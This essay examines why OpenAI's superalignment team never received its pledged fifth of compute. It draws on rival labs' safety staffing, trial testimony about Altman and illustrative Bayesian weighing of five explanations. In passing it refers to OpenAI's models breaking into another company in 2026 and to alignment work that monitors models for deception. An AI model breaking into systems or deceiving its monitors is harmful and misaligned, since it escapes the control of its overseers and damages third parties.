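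The 150 engineers outnumber the superalignment team at its closing by six to one, but they are a different kind of evidence. They are product engineers securing test environments, which is not research on controlling systems smarter than people, and Anthropic could move the engineers back to product work once it had fixed the problem.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is, both for him and for the company, to let values govern actions. His complaint, like Leike's, was about priorities. Such complaints therefore aren't confined to OpenAI, though one resignation is weak evidence about a whole company.

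Anthropic also resembles OpenAI in speeding up while its leaders call for restraint. A METR report in November found that Anthropic was using AI to develop models significantly faster, and NPR noted the concern that followed. Because both companies behave this way, competition is a simpler explanation than the character of OpenAI's leaders.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The best evidence that competition isn't the whole explanation comes from Google DeepMind. In August 2024, Rohin Shah and colleagues there wrote in a public summary of their work that its AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. That made the team about 1.9 times as large as it was at the start of 2023.

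Google and OpenAI were both racing to build the best chatbot, yet DeepMind's safety team nearly doubled while OpenAI's AGI safety staff, by Kokotajlo's count, nearly halved. If competition had forced every company to cut safety staff, DeepMind's team would have shrunk too, so something particular to OpenAI must have contributed, such as the board crisis, its executives' preferences or its greater dependence on a single product. Google could pay for safety researchers out of its advertising income, so the same competition may have hurt it less. DeepMind's growth figures count people rather than their share of the staff, and they come from a team that was trying to recruit.

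In November 2023, before OpenAI closed its superalignment team, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products. Meta's team dealt mainly with problems such as bias in existing systems, so the two closures are not closely comparable. Meta's leaders had also been much less inclined than OpenAI's to warn of extinction. A company can evidently dissolve a safety team without its leaders having lost an earlier fear, so OpenAI's closures are weaker evidence that its leaders' beliefs changed.

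Conduct matches warnings less closely at xAI, Musk's AI company. Musk has warned about dangerous AI for longer than almost anyone in the industry, yet in May 2025 xAI missed its own deadline for publishing a final safety framework, and released it that August. Disorder at a young company could easily explain the delay, but the case shows again that a leader's strong public warnings don't predict careful conduct.

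None of these companies appears to publish regular figures for its safety staff or safety compute. The figures that do come out are published without the totals needed to interpret them.

| Company | Figure available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring costs about 20% of the inference it covers | How much inference it covers |
| Google DeepMind | Its AGI safety team grew by 39% and then 37% | The size of the team and of the whole staff |
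| Anthropic | About 150 engineers moved to security and reliability | How many worked there already, and for how long the others will stay |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI and Meta were in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

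The index relies largely on what companies publish and tell the institute, so it measures policies and openness better than effort. A company could raise its grade by publishing a better framework while cutting its research staff. OpenAI received its C+ after closing two of its safety teams. The closures don't make the grade wrong, but they do make it less useful as a substitute for budget figures. The low grades for existential safety are more informative because all the companies received them, which suggests that weak preparation is not limited to OpenAI.

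### Proposals for a minimum share

Some researchers want companies to spend a fixed minimum on safety. In the best-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

Their base is research spending, not total compute. If OpenAI put about half its compute spending into research and development in 2025, as estimates collected by Gan suggest, a third of that would be about 17% of the total. In 2024, when research took about three quarters, a third would have been about 25%. A company could therefore reduce the amount it owed by shifting compute from research to serving customers, and would have an incentive to classify borderline projects as products.

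If every company had to spend a minimum amount on safety, none would lose ground to a rival by meeting it. Outsiders couldn't tell from a company spending exactly the minimum whether its leaders were terrified of the risk or indifferent to it. Only spending above the minimum would be evidence of their beliefs.

The hardest part is deciding which spending counts as safety, as it was when OpenAI widened its pledge to all its "safety efforts". If monitoring qualifies, a company that runs more dangerous agents will get credit for more safety spending. A workable rule would need a list of eligible projects, a fixed base and period, and an auditor who could see the allocations. OpenAI's 2023 pledge loosely defined a base and a period but had no list of projects and no auditor.

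Pachocki's shared safety standards take a different approach, based on what a company can show about a model before continuing to train it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three weeks after his essay, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI acknowledged that AI companies can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

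In the flood story, a minimum share would make the couple spend a certain sum on protection every year, while under a safety standard someone would measure their wall. The lender should prefer the standard if anyone knows how high the wall needs to be. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent standard should be for AI systems much smarter than people, and the compute pledge was supposed to support the research that might find out.

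## Weighing changed beliefs, changed priorities and mismanagement

Competition alone doesn't explain why OpenAI's superalignment team was short of compute, since Google DeepMind's safety team grew while OpenAI's shrank. The shortage could also reflect what OpenAI's leaders believed, what they wanted, how they ran the company, or what they had meant by the pledge. People have defended each of these explanations, though each conflicts with some of the facts.

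### A lower estimate of the risk

Lawfare suggested in 2024 that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, and some of Altman's later statements fit that reading. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Farrow and Marantz discuss Altman's June 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity", in which he admitted that nobody had solved alignment but compared the problem to the social media algorithms that tempt people to waste time. When the two reporters asked to meet OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman said that AI so far "has gone better than people thought it was going to go".

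A leader could have good reasons for such a change of mind. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Altman warned in 2019 against releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and a few years later made far more capable models free for everyone to use. Someone who releases increasingly capable models without a disaster can reasonably lower their estimate of the danger, at least for models of that kind.

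The timing fits badly with a change in beliefs, though. The team was short of compute by the winter of 2023, and perhaps from the start. It is hard to name a discovery from those few months that would have reassured a leader who was worried about superintelligence.

Altman's quarrel with safety researchers was also under way months before he promised them compute. He was alarmed by the risk but dismissive of many people who studied it. In early 2023, according to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us" and that he wanted to see much more alignment work. He also said that "traditional AI safety thinkers" revealed a lot about themselves when they described what AGI would be like.

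His later warnings are evidence against a lasting fall in his estimate of the risk. In April 2026 he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In September he told Axios that he expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". His estimate could still have dipped in 2023 and recovered after the Hugging Face break-in. Both statements are also compatible with quite a low estimate, since he gave no probability in either.

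### Products and revenue

Leike blamed the company's priorities, and Tech Brew similarly summarised Farrow and Marantz's investigation as the story of a safety mission that collapsed under commercial pressure. If that is right, safety and other unprofitable research should both have lost out to profitable work. Both seem to have done so. The team's researchers believed that the better chips went to profitable work, which OpenAI disputes, and in 2026 the company cut back video generation and scientific research.

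Altman acknowledged in court that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes on securing energy and compute, according to GeekWire. A chief executive under that pressure will be keenly aware of what the company gives up when it uses chips for research it can't sell. In the model of the safety share, this awareness corresponds to a high value of b.

But had the priorities really changed? On 1 October 2022, nine months before the pledge, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a small model that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before a rival, Stability, did. He thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces the email, which came out through Musk's lawsuit. So competition already weighed heavily with Altman before he promised anyone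 a fifth of the compute. (A leader who feared careless rivals might also want fewer of them, so the email doesn't tell us how worried he was.)

Doubts about Altman's motives go back to at least 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they didn't trust his judgement in the negotiations over OpenAI's structure and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" According to The Mendocino Voice, he explained in court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. If commercial and personal ambitions mattered this much from the beginning, the pledge was an exception to his usual priorities and the shortage reflected a return to them.

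Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios. A leader who believes this might underfund safety research this year in order to fund far more of it later. The plan is coherent, but a company in a race can find a reason to postpone the extra spending every year.

### Disorder at the top

One board member told Farrow and Marantz that the problem with Altman was "a practical inability to govern the company". In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow placed this view between that of Altman's defenders and that of the critics who call him Machiavellian. People who hold it think even a company that cared only about profit couldn't have a chief executive who kept making conflicting claims.

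The trial of Musk's lawsuit in April and May 2026 produced sworn evidence for this. Murati said in recorded testimony that she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was "creating chaos", setting executives against one another and undermining her as technology chief, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* adds that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board.

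RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". The file ran to seventy pages of internal Slack messages. If that year ended when the board removed Altman in November 2023, Sutskever was already gathering evidence when he and Leike announced the compute pledge. He may have hoped that making the pledge public would make Altman keep it.

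Conflicting messages from Altman could have left the safety team short of chips even if nobody had decided to withhold them. He might have told Leike that safety would get its promised fifth, and told Murati that nothing must delay the next product. Murati could then have turned down Leike's request for chips, believing she was following instructions, while Leike believed the company had broken its word. No witness is known to have described this exchange, but it is the kind of thing we would expect from Murati's testimony. A manager who avoids conflict is apt to promise the same chips to two people, and Altman wrote in April 2026 that he had made "many" mistakes and was "conflict-averse", according to Information Age's *Sam Altman's home attacked twice after incendiary article*.

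Altman refused in court to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and called the episode miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When asked whether he always told the truth, he answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

Nearly everyone who testified about OpenAI's leadership had something at stake. Murati runs a competing company. She had also helped refuse the team's requests, so it is convenient for her to say that Altman caused the confusion. But she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, which doesn't help her as a rival and makes the rest of her testimony more believable. Sutskever has his own company too, and he has to justify voting to fire Altman, which he soon said he regretted. Shivon Zilis, a former director, works for Musk's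 company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. She said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about hearing nothing before ChatGPT's release.

OpenAI's side had interests at least as large. Musk's lawyer put Brockman's OpenAI stake at about $30 billion, and Achiam testified that his own was worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, told the court, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He joined the board in August 2024, three months after the superalignment team closed, so he couldn't have seen the decisions about the team's compute.

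Disorder has a serious weakness as an explanation, because a disorganized company should sometimes give its safety team too many chips as well as too few, and nobody has reported it giving too many. Senior people received the team's requests and routinely refused them. Someone could reply that chips in a disorganized company go to whoever argues best, and that the team had lost Sutskever, its best advocate. That may well be true, but it would mean that disorder only made the team vulnerable, and that somebody refused it chips because they preferred other work.

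### What the verdict settled

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the time limit of two to three years had run out. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict cleared OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of liability because Musk had sued too late. It did not settle whether they had betrayed the company's mission, and it does not show that the jurors disbelieved Murati or Sutskever. Even if Musk had sued in time and won on his two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the court would have ruled on OpenAI's obligations under its founding purpose and on who had profited, not on how dangerous its leaders thought AI was.

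The judge kept that subject largely out of the courtroom. When Musk testified that the worst case was that "AI kills everyone", she told him not to make such statements again. KTVU and The Mendocino Voice reported no question or answer about the 20% in their accounts of Altman's testimony. The trial produced sworn evidence about how Altman ran OpenAI, but none about whether he had ever planned to deliver the compute.

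An earlier inquiry might have filled part of the gap. After OpenAI reinstated Altman in 2023, it had outside investigators look into the allegations behind his removal. They produced no written report, according to Tech Brew.

### A promise without a budget

The blogger thezvi thinks superalignment was "always fake". Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic is evidence for this, and so is the plan's history. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman talked about endowing a prize before OpenAI set up the team, but over several meetings in the spring of 2023 he stopped mentioning the prize and argued for an in-house team. OpenAI announced the team in July and promised it a fifth of its compute. The plan changed so quickly that OpenAI may never have budgeted for it.

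Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI describe an earlier promise that was also undermined. The company's charter said that OpenAI would stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and would help that rival instead. When Microsoft invested in 2019, Amodei's most important safety demand was to keep this clause, and Altman agreed. As the deal closed, Amodei found that it gave Microsoft the power to block OpenAI from merging with such a rival. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, and Altman says he doesn't remember their confrontation over the deal. Still, someone who believed Amodei's account would have been less surprised by what happened to the 20% promise.

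Farrow told WNYC that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment". Such a person can make a promise sincerely without having budgeted for it. This makes the explanation less sinister than the word "fake" suggests.

The wording of the pledge is some evidence that it was more than publicity. It covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, and spread it over four years. These limits made the promise smaller, and a company that wanted only publicity could have left them out, so somebody at OpenAI seems to have considered how much compute the pledge would require. Sutskever and Leike, who wrote the announcement, surely hoped to receive that compute. They may have seen the pledge as a budget, while the people who controlled the hardware saw it as publicity.

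### A better use for the compute

When Altman and Brockman answered Leike in May 2024, they stressed testing real models. Pachocki's history of OpenAI's reasoning models suggests that the company had found a promising safety method outside the superalignment team. OpenAI later published a statement of principles in Altman's name that includes the line "we will learn quickly and course correct" (TechRadar, *We will learn quickly and course correct*).

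An OpenAI alignment researcher who posts as roon made the best case for this explanation in April 2026. Roon wrote that the alignment team was one of the company's largest research programmes and had among the most compute. When OpenAI dissolved particular teams, roon said, it was usually because of the people in them and not because the company had abandoned their work. According to roon, the alignment work, which includes looking for deception and monitoring models' reasoning, dealt with existential danger "no more or less than the original superalignment team". Thezvi, who quotes the exchange, agrees that the work is worth doing but thinks it mostly helps with present and near-future systems.

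If roon is right, OpenAI has moved the compute to a better place, and roon should know, as a staff member on the team. But leaders who had changed their view of method would probably also be keen to describe the new approach. When Farrow and Marantz pressed Altman for specifics, he offered "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". In court, Kolter said that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. That is around 4% of its staff, about the same share as Kokotajlo's figure of 30 people in 2023, but Kolter also counted those who build guardrails and investigate misuse. Neither roon nor Kolter gave a figure for compute.

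### Predictions and observations

The table compares the five explanations with what people have reported. "Expected" means the observation would be unsurprising if the explanation were true, "odd" means it would need some further reason, and "possible" means it could easily have occurred or not.

| Observation | Risk belief fell | Priorities changed | Mismanagement | Never meant as a budget | Changed view of method |
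|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team got far less than a fifth | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Nobody settled how to count the 20% | Odd | Odd | Expected | Expected | Odd |
| Executives routinely refused extra requests | Expected | Expected | Odd | Possible | Expected |
| The team reportedly had the worst chips | Possible | Expected | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Murati described conflicting messages from Altman | Possible | Possible | Expected | Expected | Possible |
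| Altman warned of danger again in 2026 | Odd | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| OpenAI published no breakdown of its safety compute | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Odd |

The team never got the promised compute. This is the best-known fact about the pledge, but it helps least in deciding among the five explanations, because all five lead us to expect it.

### Putting numbers on the comparison

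Probability theory has a simple rule for combining such judgements. Give each explanation a starting probability, called a prior. Multiply it by the likelihood, which is how probable the observation would be if that explanation were true. Then divide each result by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

new probability = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all the explanations)

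Only the likelihood ratio between two explanations determines how far the evidence shifts the odds between them. If the evidence is twice as likely under mismanagement as under changed priorities, it doubles the odds of mismanagement relative to changed priorities, whatever the prior odds were.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Each of the five explanations has a prior of 0.2. The likelihoods of OpenAI not delivering the compute to the team are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, in the order of the table's columns. Multiplying each by the prior gives 0.16, 0.16, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.16, which add up to 0.8. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 20%, 20%, 17.5%, 22.5% and 20%, so the broken promise that made the headlines hardly changes them.

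The company reportedly had no agreed way of counting the 20%. Leaders who had meant the pledge as a budget, and later changed their beliefs, priorities or methods, would probably have told somebody how to count it first, so we can give this report a probability of 0.3 under each of those three explanations. We can give it 0.7 under mismanagement, since disorderly companies leave things undefined, and 0.8 under a promise that nobody meant as a budget, since nobody would have needed a definition. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities gives 0.06 for each of the first three explanations, 0.1225 for mismanagement and 0.18 for a promise not meant as a budget. Dividing each by their total, 0.4825, gives about 12% for each of the first three, 25% for mismanagement and 37% for a promise not meant as a budget. The lack of an agreed count separates the explanations far more than the shortfall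 did.

Other people would choose other numbers. Someone who thinks companies leave most of their promises vague might replace each 0.3 with 0.5. Another might find Leike convincing and start with a prior of 40% on changed priorities and 15% on each of the other explanations. A third might add the executives' routine refusals as evidence, with likelihoods of 0.7, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7.

| Calculation | Risk belief fell | Priorities changed | Mismanagement | Never meant as a budget | Changed view of method |
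|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After the unmet pledge | 20% | 20% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 20% |
| After "no agreed way of counting" as well | 12% | 12% | 25% | 37% | 12% |
| The same, if vague promises are common | 17% | 17% | 20% | 30% | 17% |
| The same as the third row, starting from Leike's view | 10% | 27% | 21% | 31% | 10% |
| The third row plus the refusals | 15% | 17% | 13% | 39% | 15% |

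The explanation that the promise was never meant as a budget remains the most likely in every version, though often by a small margin. Mismanagement's rank is much less stable. It is second once the report about counting is included, and last once the refusals are added. The probability that the leaders came to see the risk as lower never rises above its starting value in the table, and never gets close to zero.

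### Counting one report twice

The report that nobody had defined the 20% comes from a single anonymous person who spoke to Kahn. If another newspaper printed the same account and a reader treated it as new evidence, multiplying by 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3 again, the chance that the pledge was never a budget would rise from 37% to 51%. A third article would raise it to 60%. But if all three reporters had spoken to the same former employee, the later articles would add no evidence and the estimate should stay at 37%.

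The second report's weight as evidence depends on how probable it was under each explanation, given the first report. If there is an 80% chance that both came from the same person, who would tell the same story each time, the likelihood becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 under the explanations where it was 0.3, 0.94 under mismanagement and 0.96 under no budget. These likelihoods are nearly equal, so the 37% rises only to 39%.

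With OpenAI, it is easy to mistake repeated evidence for independent evidence. The figure of 1% to 2% of compute appears in a magazine, a newsletter, a blog and a state's legal complaint, but all four trace back to Farrow and Marantz. At the trial, Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to them or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. But Sutskever had gathered his file for the directors, so Toner and McCauley had partly based their opinion of Altman on his evidence. The four accounts are still stronger evidence than one would be, though weaker than four independent accounts.

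### Several explanations at once

The calculation so far assumes that exactly one explanation is true, which is almost certainly wrong because several people led OpenAI. Altman could have made a promise without a budget in mind, Murati could have put products first, and the board crisis could have removed the one person able to argue with either of them.

Treating the explanations as mutually exclusive also distorts the estimate of what the leaders believed. In the third row of the table, the chance that they became less worried fell from 20% to 12% because of the missing definition, which is not evidence that they were still worried. Leaders who never planned to deliver the compute might also have stopped worrying.

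It is better to ask separately whether the leaders' belief in the risk fell and whether the pledge was ever a budget. Suppose there is a 30% chance that belief fell and, independently, a 50% chance that the pledge was never a budget. If there was no budget, the chance of a shortfall is 90% whatever the leaders believed. If there was one, the chance is 80% for leaders whose belief fell and 40% for the rest. Learning of the shortfall then raises the chance that belief fell from 30% to 36%. The chance of the definition being missing is 80% if there was no budget and 30% if there was. Taking this into account as well raises the chance that there was never a budget to 82% and lowers the chance that belief fell to 33%.

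The shortfall was weak evidence of a changed belief, and the missing definition makes it half as strong because it could also explain the shortfall. Similarly, if the lender in the flood story found out that the couple had never asked what a policy would cost, the lender could infer very little from the lapse about their view of the river.

### When beliefs follow interests

Changed beliefs are also hard to separate from changed priorities because people tend to reach conclusions that suit them. They do this by looking harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. It differs from lying because the person sincerely believes the conclusion.

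A small bias in weighing evidence is enough to lower a leader's estimate of risk. For example, a leader might start by putting the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Over two years, the leader sees four reassuring findings that should each halve the odds and four alarming ones that should each double them. A neutral reader would end up back at 10%. But the leader takes the reassuring findings at face value and gives the alarming ones half the weight, so each alarming finding multiplies the odds by about 1.4 instead of 2. The leader's odds end up at 1 to 36, a probability of 2.7%.

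That is close to the mixed case in the model of the safety share, where the cut from 20% to 2% resulted from both a fall in the risk belief to 2.9% and a rise in the value of other work. Under motivated reasoning, the two changes have one cause. ChatGPT's success makes compute more valuable elsewhere, and the danger starts to look smaller to people who want to use it there. It is then hard to say whether such a leader changed beliefs or priorities, because the change in priorities caused the change in belief.

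Altman's critics say his statements about risk have followed his interests. Thezvi writes that he played up the danger when that was useful and now increasingly plays it down. A comment under Ozzie's *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging* relays the view that he has no consistent set of beliefs and says whatever helps him reach his goals. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. According to Marantz, he had to recruit frightened researchers at the time, and did so by telling them he was as scared as they were.

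Altman's statements fit this pattern less neatly than the critics suggest. He signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and even thezvi suspects that he stayed candid for longer than was good for business. Alarm can also help sell a product. In September 2026, with Astra's release expected any day, Altman called the coming models "sobering". Four days later he was cheerfully describing how cheap software would make new kinds of startup viable, as The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* pointed out. If both fear and optimism can serve a chief executive's interests, almost anything he says will look self-interested, which makes the charge hard to test.

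Altman's defence is that AI changes extremely quickly and that some people want a leader whose views never change. This is partly fair, and Farrow accepted that people evolve. But someone who follows the evidence should sometimes move against their own interest. The clearest such move in Altman's record is his support in 2026 for slower development, which came after OpenAI's models had broken into another company.

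Private records, unlike public statements, could show which of these accounts is right. If Altman was only telling audiences what they wanted to hear, his private estimate of the risk should have stayed steady while his speeches changed. If self-interest shaped his beliefs, his private estimate should have fallen as OpenAI's products succeeded, without much new evidence to explain it. If he honestly changed his mind, he should be able to name a finding that persuaded him, and it should also have persuaded people at other companies with different interests.

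### Records that would separate the explanations

The most useful document would be OpenAI's compute budget for the third quarter of 2023, the first after the pledge. If it has a line for superalignment with a method for counting the 20%, the pledge was a budget and something changed later. If it has no such line and nobody requested one in a memo, the leaders probably never meant the pledge as a budget. Two memos assigning the same chips to different teams would be good evidence of mismanagement. A memo reassigning the 20% to other alignment work, with reasons, would support the explanation that the leaders changed their view of method.

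Budgets record what leaders did, so an observer can't use them alone to distinguish changed beliefs from changed priorities. That would require private written forecasts by individual leaders, with probabilities and dates, preferably from both before and after ChatGPT's success. Such records may exist. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal, in which he wrote in 2017 that one plan for the company would "take me to" a billion dollars. Someone that frank about money in a journal might have been equally frank about extinction. However, executives may have stopped keeping journals because of the trial.

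Outside pressure can make leaders with different beliefs act alike. After Leike's posts in May 2024, the senators' letter that July or the break-in of 2026, even a chief executive who thought catastrophe impossible would have had good reason to spend more on safety. Decisions from the quieter months before May 2024 are therefore much better evidence of what leaders believed. It would help to know whether any executive argued for the team's requests in those months, and whether OpenAI listed other safety teams as recipients of the 20% before the senators asked about it. A 2023 document listing those teams would support Kwon's claim that the pledge had always covered the whole company, and it would remove much of the case that OpenAI broke its word.

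More testimony about Altman's character would add little. OpenAI could release the 2023 chip allocations itself, and its rivals would learn almost nothing from them because the chips are now at least three years old.
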